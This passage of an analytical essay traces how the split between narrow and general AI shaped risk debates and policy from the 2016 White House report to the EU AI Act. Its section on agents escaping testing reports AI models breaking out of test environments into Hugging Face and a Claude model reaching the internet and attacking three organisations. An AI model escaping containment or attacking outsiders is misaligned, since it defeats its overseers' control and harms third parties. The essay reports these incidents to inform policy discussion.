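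The suggested benchmarks were sensible, but machines would reach them at different times. AlphaZero used one method for three board games a year later, and language models soon handled a far wider range of tasks, but none of these systems could clean a house. A government waiting for a house-cleaning robot would have missed the language models. Benchmarks are useful only if someone decides beforehand which ones count and what to do when a machine reaches them.

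### What the 2021 panel changed

In September 2021 a second AI100 panel published its own report and annotated the first one. Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021), in *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, state that many of the harms the first panel had foreseen were "no longer hypothetical". According to the note on "general purpose" AI, both panels thought artificial general intelligence did not yet exist, though the second described progress towards it. AI100's printed list of annotations runs to several pages and even mentions the Segway scooter, but it has no comment on the first report's sentences about an imminent threat or superhuman robots. The second panel may have agreed with them, or may not have thought them worth discussing.

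The second panel did correct other predictions. It called the first panel's expectations for self-driving cars by 2020 overly optimistic and judged the fears of widespread job losses premature. The first panel had therefore overestimated how soon some narrow systems would change daily life, while expecting every new application to need years of separate work. Both mistakes look like the ordinary errors of people who expect the near future to resemble their current projects. A wish to play down AI can't alone explain why the panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars.

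Gillian Hadfield, a member of the second panel, told ActuIA that the first report "only briefly addressed risks and challenges". The second devoted much more space to biased decisions, disinformation and misplaced trust in algorithms. These harms come from narrow AI, so setting general AI aside was no reason to ignore them. If the first panel paid too little attention to them as well, its optimism must have had other causes.

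The second panel also wrote that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes "more concerning" as they grow more capable and society relies on them more. This was a clear change of tone, but the panel gave it only a sentence before moving on to "subtler dangers at present". News coverage still used the old division. Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021), published 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, set aside "sci-fi worries about ultra-intelligent machines" because they would require far more capable AI. It treated systems that don't work as intended as the larger concern, although a superintelligent machine pursuing the wrong goal would also be such a system.

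### Seven years to a federal rule

The US government first placed duties specifically on the developers of broadly capable AI models on 30 October 2023, just over seven years after the council's report. An executive order by President Joe Biden required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and share the results of safety tests. Three months earlier, the White House had obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

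The order covered models that could be used in many contexts and might be dangerous in some of them, such as by helping people make weapons, whether or not they matched a person at everything, as the council's definition of general AI required. In 2016 the council had described a chasm between narrow systems and human-level ones, with nothing in between. This was probably the most harmful feature of the boundary, because the next systems to arrive were broad but worse than people at many tasks. The Stanford panel's spectrum could include such systems, but the panel didn't use it to think about risk.

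Only about three of the seven years should count as delay, because such a rule would have had nothing to cover in 2016, and arguably nothing until large language models appeared around 2020. Politics can explain some of those three years. The Obama administration left office three months after the council reported, and the next one was more interested in American leadership in AI and in removing barriers to it. The order came 11 months after ChatGPT, which also suggests that ChatGPT's release mattered more than a new definition of intelligence.

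The White House report fits the four conditions for delay better than any earlier case. The council cited an existing boundary as a reason why a stated risk should have little effect on policy. The Stanford panel did something similar, though its 15-year limit and focus on cities would have excluded most long-term risks anyway. The condition about outcomes is partly met, because the government later acted on risks from broadly capable models and the second AI100 panel expressed more concern about control. But the catastrophe Bostrom described has not happened, and official concern doesn't prove that it will.

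The case that the distinction between narrow and general AI changed policy is still weak. Without it, the council might have put more money into control research or decided in advance what to do when a benchmark was met. It might also have adopted Hibbard's plan for finding powerful AI systems, which would have given the government several years' practice before it needed to inspect any. But Hibbard expected many people to object that openness would hurt competing companies and countries, and that objection doesn't depend on the distinction.

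## Language models and the dispute over understanding, 2019 to 2026

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained only to predict the next word of a text. It could also answer questions, summarise articles and translate a little. This conflicted with the view of both expert groups of 2016, which thought that each new use of AI needed its own methods.

Between 2019 and 2026, people argued about whether language models understand anything. Some who said no also said that the largest risks did not need attention yet, as the delay claim predicts, but others were among the first to warn about language models.

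### One training task, many abilities

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. To write, it picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

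As OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), such a varied collection of text contains natural demonstrations of many tasks, including translation and summarising, even though this procedure includes no instructions for either. People quote a French sentence and then give the English, or end a long post with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a one-line summary. A model that predicts well what comes after "TL;DR" has learned something about summarising, and a user can prompt it for a summary by typing "TL;DR" after an article.

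GPT-2 was tested on working out what a pronoun refers to. In a classic example, the police refused the protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the protesters. GPT-2 got 70.7 percent of these questions right without any training on the test. The previous record was 63.7 percent, and people score above 92 percent. GPT-2 was worse than specialised systems at translation and summarising, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

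GPT-2 was somewhere between narrow and general AI, where the White House council had seen a chasm. OpenAI expected performance to improve with more data and computing power, and in 2020 it released GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters and performed much better.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse or spam. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

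Many researchers thought it was a publicity stunt. Mark Riedl, in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, said OpenAI got to talk about saving the world "by ramping up the fear of AI". Anima Anandkumar accused the lab of using the danger as clickbait, according to the machine learning blog Approximately Correct. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called the text generator "old hat" and reprinted a joke by Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, that every new human could also spread fake news. "Should we stop making babies then?" he asked.

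LeCun's joke compares GPT-2 to a person, so it doesn't depend on the program being stupid. The academics' main complaint was that the model wasn't novel. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised this as the view that GPT-2 was "nothing special", because it was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before. Novelty is a sensible standard for judging a paper's contribution to research but a poor one for judging harm, because a spammer can use a model whether or not its algorithm is original.

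Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was sure that people would misuse the model but didn't know whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that another organisation could train its own copy for about $100,000. Withholding the model would therefore stop the small groups that might build defences, but not a foreign government running a disinformation campaign.

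The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. Some evidence of those dangers came later. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell prompted the small public version of GPT-2 with the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and it wrote a passage she called "stunningly articulate — and terrifying". Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* reported that readers noticed errors in machine-written news stories but could still find the stories believable.

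OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. By the time it published the full model, it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far", according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). So the critics were largely right about GPT-2. But OpenAI had also said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that the problems of large models would grow over time, and later models were much more useful to spammers and propagandists.

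The ridicule is weak evidence for the delay claim. The critics discounted a stated risk mostly because they saw no new science in the model and distrusted OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI took its precautions anyway.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The argument about understanding had started with a blog post and a long quarrel on Twitter in 2018, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set out one side of it in a prize-winning paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

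"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is brilliant at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

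This works for a while because most small talk follows familiar patterns. If A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send back the sort of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out an answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. To understand e is to recover i, which usually concerns something outside language, such as a bear. A system trained only on form, the words themselves, is given expressions without the intentions behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are connected.

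John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, reached a similar conclusion, but Searle assumed that the machine's answers would be perfect. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail, so evidence can count for or against their claim in a way it couldn't for Searle's. They tried the bear question on GPT-2 and printed its useless answers in an appendix. Later models answer it easily, but that doesn't refute the argument, because those models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas the octopus had seen only A and B's messages. A fair test needs a problem whose answer isn't in the training text.

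The best reply is that people's intentions, and the world they are writing about, affect which sentences they write and in what order, so a good enough predictor might reconstruct some of both from text alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that suited the new board.

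This is good evidence against the idea that prediction can only produce surface patterns. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the board position, while no collection of messages completely determines what an island is like. One can also still say that a board position is only another pattern, while a coconut is something A can eat. The disagreement is then about the definition of "meaning", and taking a side no longer helps much in predicting what a model will be able to do.

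Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a less careful reply in December 2022, tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The term "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender's next paper. Bender reads the tweet as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined Altman's claim to be building artificial intelligence. She has a point, since Altman asserted without evidence that people work the same way as language models.

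### A warning built on denying understanding

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. They used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings together words it has seen, based on how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. They wrote that language models are "not performing natural language understanding" and succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form.

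This denial made them more worried. People can't help imagining a mind behind fluent text, as ELIZA's users did in the 1960s, so they take a model's output as meaningful when nobody meant anything by it. If the model has absorbed prejudice from its training data, it will repeat that prejudice while sounding knowledgeable. They also warned that extremists could use such models to fill recruitment forums with convincing messages.

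Size made the data harder to check. Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity, because young people and rich countries contribute more of it, and that white supremacist and misogynistic views are overrepresented. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document. They also warned about energy use, citing an estimate that one automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. (Google researchers later argued that this estimate was far too high.)

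Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. Google had asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names, saying the paper ignored relevant research. Google had an interest in the matter because it was building large language models itself. If anything delayed recognition of these risks, it was more likely this kind of pressure than the belief that models don't understand, since the people who warned of the risks held that belief.

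### Claims that general AI had begun

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They made up unusual tasks because the model's training data might have included the answers to standard tests. They asked it to write a proof that there are infinitely many primes, with every line rhyming. They also had it draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. When they removed the horn from the code, the model could put it back in the right place.

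"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper from Microsoft Research, concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of an AGI system. The word "incomplete" matters, because the paper also reported that GPT-4 planned badly and made silly errors in arithmetic. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments on the same version of the model, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which built it. Still, inventing new tasks for the model was a sensible way to separate ability from memory.

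Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, went further that October in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the best language models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. In their view, a flawed machine can still be general if it handles many topics, tasks and languages and can follow new instructions. They thought people resisted this conclusion partly out of attachment to other theories of AI or to the idea that humans are special.

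This sets a lower bar than the White House council's definition, which required a machine to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. It's a reasonable use of the word "general", but it settles less than the title suggests. Someone who knew exactly what GPT-4 could and couldn't do would learn nothing more about its dangers from hearing it called AGI.

### Apple's puzzles

From late 2024, companies released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers first train them to predict text, then reward them for solving problems correctly. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models on puzzles they could make harder step by step.

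One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each level and checked every move with a simulator.

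Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both solved almost none of the hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and near that point their reasoning got shorter, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be reaching "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

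Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. His most damaging point was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across, and Apple had marked the models wrong for failing. He also said the models were running out of space for their answers. They could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, though he admitted he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

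The complaint about space is weaker than it looks, because at Lawsen's count of 10 tokens (pieces of words) per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. Lawsen noticed this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answer in an appendix that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and that stopping early to save space would not explain a wrong move. They dropped the impossible river puzzles and the largest towers. They also defended their ban on computer programs by citing the Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools well without understanding the problem.

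Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem, but the model still struggled from about 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. The model did solve river puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three, puzzles that have very few solutions.

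So Apple had found a real weakness in models' ability to carry out long procedures, but had overstated it. Most people would also slip up somewhere in 255 written moves, and nobody would conclude from that that they can't reason. Newspapers reported the paper as a warning about the limits of AI, but none of these three papers argues that a model that fails at the Tower of Hanoi is safe.

### From passing tests to new mathematics

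In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they define general intelligence as strong performance across many domains and argue that people wrongly add other requirements. They say it can't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human would qualify, and that it doesn't require a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

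Chen and colleagues described three levels of evidence. The lowest requires a machine to hold an adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels and said the third was unnecessary, since few people reach it either. They also responded to one version of the stochastic parrot objection, which holds that a system that only recombines its training data must fail on truly new problems.

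By the end of the year there was much better evidence on that point. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the user djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. By that count, 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades by giving a method that finds the links connecting a network with the lowest total weight, without using randomness and in time proportional to the network's size. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. A model can't copy a whole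 answer that nobody has published, though it can build on earlier human work.

This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who wrote about systems trained on form alone, because the newer models were also rewarded for correct solutions. Mathematics is also the subject where manipulating form can achieve the most, since a computer can check a formal proof without knowing what the symbols mean. But if manipulating form is enough to settle questions that people had failed to answer for decades, then saying that a machine "only" manipulates form is no reassurance about what else it might do.

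In her encyclopedia article, published in June 2026, Bender keeps to the older position, arguing that chatbots still only manipulate linguistic form and that testers who report "reasoning" may be misreading a system that outputs likely next words. She adds that the different things people call AI are separate, purpose-built systems. This is true of a chess program and a program that predicts protein shapes, but it is a poor description of a language model that translates, writes software and proves theorems.

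The same article shows that Bender takes harm seriously despite her denial. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot would act as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender objects that this lets politicians avoid responsibility for judgements they were elected to make. She also warns about surveillance, badly paid data workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. These harms can occur even if the machine isn't intelligent, and some of them are worse in that case.

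### Denying understanding and dismissing catastrophe

LeCun fits the delay claim most closely. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that debating existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. A year later the *Wall Street Journal* asked him about the fear that AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger people, and he called it "complete B.S." He argued that language models can't really reason or plan, and don't understand the physical world.

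Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, was looking at the same models. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had long assumed that the brain learned better than any artificial network. GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain but knew much more than any one person, which made him think its way of learning might be better. Copies of a model can also share what each has learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking. He came to insist that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word well.

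Hinton changed his views of the models and of the danger together, while LeCun changed neither. This suggests that beliefs about understanding affect how people judge catastrophic risk. But Hinton says that new evidence overturned his forecast, and he doesn't say that he had been using the wrong definition of intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas accepted that the models were intelligent but wasn't alarmed about extinction. In 2023, a few months before he and Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue AI was extremely unlikely. They wrote that current models arguably "possess a form of intelligence and understanding of the world", but that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep people alive. They also argued that a fully automated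 economy would take a long time to build, that people could intervene at each stage, and that focusing on extinction would draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

The claim about intervening has a weakness Norbert Wiener pointed out in 1960, which is that people can only stop something going wrong if they notice it in time. But the argument doesn't depend on denying that machines understand. It is also possible to doubt that machines understand and still consider them dangerous, as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, does. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He argued that an unreliable machine can do serious damage without being superintelligent if people connect it to everything.

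That letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" was a risk to humanity. Its authors objected that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that companies were already causing. They had warned early about bias and deception, but they also dismissed a larger danger by denying that the systems were intelligent. People who denied that language models understand therefore don't divide neatly into those who warned of danger and those who dismissed it.

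LeCun's statements clearly meet the first two conditions for delay, because he invoked a boundary and gave it as his reason to discount a stated risk. The reply to the pause letter nearly does the same. The condition about outcomes is partly met. Hinton and Bengio came to accept a danger they had thought remote, and a model that supplies the main ideas for a new algorithm is hard to describe as unable to reason. But no AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale they fear.

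There is less reason to think LeCun would have worried sooner without the boundary. In September 2019, before anyone was arguing about whether GPT-4 understood things, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that evolution gave people a drive to dominate and that machines won't have one unless somebody builds it in. That argument applies to a machine of any intelligence. LeCun also worked for a company that wanted to give its models away without new restrictions, though his views seem too consistent for that to be the main explanation.

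The simple claim that denying understanding delayed concern about AI risk is wrong for bias, deception and misuse. Bender and colleagues warned about these in 2021 because they thought the models understood nothing. But the denial could have delayed preparation for dangers that come from competence, such as a model that plans well or finds weaknesses in software. Someone who believed in 2021 that language models would succeed only at tasks a parrot could do had little reason to prepare for those dangers.

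## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

In April 2021, a month after Bender and colleagues published their warning about stochastic parrots, the European Commission proposed the first comprehensive law on AI. The officials who drafted it sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so they didn't have to decide whether language models understand anything. But a language model has no particular purpose. The EU agreed on rules for such models only in December 2023, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

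The definition in the AI Act determined which companies had legal duties, whereas definitions in the earlier cases could at most influence how people thought about a risk.

### Sorting by purpose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the proposal, sets out three levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens' trustworthiness. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security before anyone could sell them. Other systems would have few duties or none. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, gives an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of all AI would count as high-risk.

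A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, such as a medical device, or because its use was on a list that included hiring, education and border control. Either way, the classification depended on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission took this approach from product safety law.

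The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by their intended purpose, which works well for a program sold to rank job applicants. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could also rank applicants if someone pasted in their CVs, but OpenAI didn't sell it for that. A firm that turned GPT-3 into a hiring tool would have had all the duties of a high-risk provider, while OpenAI would have had none.

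The Commission had a reasonable argument for regulating AI by use. The same program is harmless when it suggests recipes and risky when it rejects job applicants, so it makes sense to regulate the risky use. But the Commission could add new uses to the list of high-risk uses only within the areas already on it. It could have added another use in education, but it could not have added a model on the grounds that the model could do many things. According to minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

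### Too general to regulate

The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromise texts.

Slovenia chaired the Council of the EU in late 2021. Its first compromise text, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, turned the gap into an explicit exemption. It stated that general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose, so selling or using one should not trigger any of the law's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the text's examples, which include speech recognition, question answering and translation. A speech recogniser counted as general-purpose because many different products could use it, so the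 term covered far more than AGI.

The White House council set general AI aside in 2016 because it didn't exist yet. Slovenia cited generality as its reason for setting general-purpose systems aside, even though companies were already selling them.

The Slovenian text also narrowed the definition of AI to exclude traditional software that is "normally not considered as artificial intelligence", which makes the scope of the law depend partly on what people usually call AI. It excluded AI systems used only for research and development as well. This exclusion attracted less attention than the other changes, but it became important in 2026.

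France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption in May. Its draft covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers lighter duties (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). Some governments welcomed this, while others insisted the law should not cover such systems at all.

The companies that built the models sided with the second group. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft wrote that nobody could meet the high-risk requirements "without knowing the purpose" of a tool. OpenAI argued in September 2022 that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but admitted that people could put it to high-risk uses (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The US government sent the Council a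 paper with similar objections. All of them wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a model to a risky use.

That would have shifted a large cost from the big companies to their customers. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, noticed this and advised its members not to sign an industry letter against the new rules. In Parliament, the Greens and the Left wanted to class any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk, while the conservative ECR group wanted no duties imposed on systems just for being general-purpose.

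Microsoft had a point, because a developer can't check how accurately its model assesses asylum claims if it doesn't know that anyone will use it for that. But only the developer knows what went into the training data and can retrain the model. This supports dividing the duties, as France had proposed, rather than exempting the developer.

On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted its common position. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* explains that the position kept general-purpose systems within the Act's scope but left the Commission to work out their obligations later. Schyns called this kicking the can down the road and expected it to postpone the question by at least a year and a half.

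### Parliament's rules and the final deal

ChatGPT's popularity made that postponement hard to defend. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a position that added a new category, "foundation models", for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Providers of these models would have to assess risks, prevent the models from generating illegal content and disclose whether the training data included copyrighted material.

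Parliament had also dropped earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, referring to OpenAI. OpenAI disliked that wording and supported the new category. But Parliament's text was still less favorable to OpenAI than the Slovenian text, under which it would have had no duties as the developer of GPT-3.

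The last dispute came from governments. Days before the final round of talks, France, Germany and Italy still didn't support the proposed compromise on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Eighteen months earlier, France had brought general-purpose systems into the law. Since then, the French start-up Mistral had begun building language models, and Germany had its own company, Aleph Alpha. Like John Tyndall, France seems to have adjusted its description to suit its interests. But France was chairing the talks in 2022, and the chair is supposed to broker agreement, so that year's draft may never have reflected its own preference.

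When the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the category had become "general-purpose AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider sells it. Generality, once a reason for exemption, was now the criterion for regulation. The definition requires neither understanding nor human-level ability, so a company can't escape it by arguing that its model is only a stochastic parrot.

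All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these duties began on 2 August 2025.

### The line at 10^25 operations

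Most of the burden therefore depends on which models have systemic risk. The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this means a model could meet the test one year and fail it the next because competitors had improved, even though it was no less dangerous.

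The Act supplements this changing standard with a fixed threshold for training compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the provider may argue otherwise.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. Training the same model on 4.2 trillion tokens would bring it to about 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold, but 5 percent more text is unlikely to make a model noticeably more dangerous. A model with only 100 billion parameters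 would also exceed the threshold if it were trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10^25.

Any fixed threshold has this problem, but a compute threshold also has advantages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as a pragmatic, indirect proxy for risk that regulators can quantify and use early. A developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Since GPT-2, more training has also tended to produce broader abilities. Calculating compute only involves multiplying three numbers, so it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is.

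The same paper warns that better methods will let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. The threshold also counts only the computation used to build a model, so it misses abilities that come from letting the model reason for longer in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on figures the companies report themselves. It also mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would exempt more models. The Commission can change the number without a new law.

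ESM3, a model of proteins, shows a different weakness. Training it took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Commission could still designate it, since it can decide that a model below the line has equivalent capabilities or impact. (President Biden's 2023 order had a separate line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which ESM3 would have crossed.)

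But ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose, which is debatable because it works only with proteins. A model that could help design a pathogen would be dangerous even if it couldn't write a sentence, but the Act's rules on systemic risk wouldn't apply if it were too narrow to count as general-purpose. The capability thresholds that some developers set for their own models address this problem more directly because they specify the dangerous ability.

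### Agents that escaped from testing

The Commission's powers to investigate providers and fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales began on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also said that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Two days before its powers began, the Commission said it was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's list of systemic risks, which Fortune (2026) quoted that day, included "loss of control" and "cyber offense".

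OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

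Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during testing. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an escaped agent ran on an unreleased model, a company could argue that the model did not legally count as a general-purpose AI model at the time of the break-in.

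The opposing argument is that providers must reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025) as well as from their sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument seems convincing for a model already on the market when the company tested it. It is weaker for an unreleased model, because the duty applies only to general-purpose AI models, whose definition excludes models still in research.

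The research exemption makes sense for ordinary products, because a faulty prototype toaster endangers only the laboratory until it is sold. An AI agent with internet access, however, may harm outsiders while it is still a prototype. The exemption has nothing to do with intelligence, but it rests on the same assumption as the 2021 proposal, that the danger begins when a product goes into use.

### How much delay the definition caused

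The first duties for general-purpose models took effect four years and three months after the Commission's proposal, and enforcement began a year later. Negotiations up to the deal took nearly 32 of those 63 months, final approval and publication nearly 8, and the transition periods 24. The EU's data protection regulation took longer. It was proposed in January 2012 and applied from May 2018, more than six years later.

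The negotiations are the only stage the definition could have lengthened. Foundation models were one of the last issues settled in 2023, but governments and Parliament were also disagreeing over police use of facial recognition, so the dispute about models probably added a few months at most. The upper limit is the 26 months between the Commission's proposal and Parliament's rules for foundation models, but the definition could account for all of that only if the rest of the law could also have moved that much faster.

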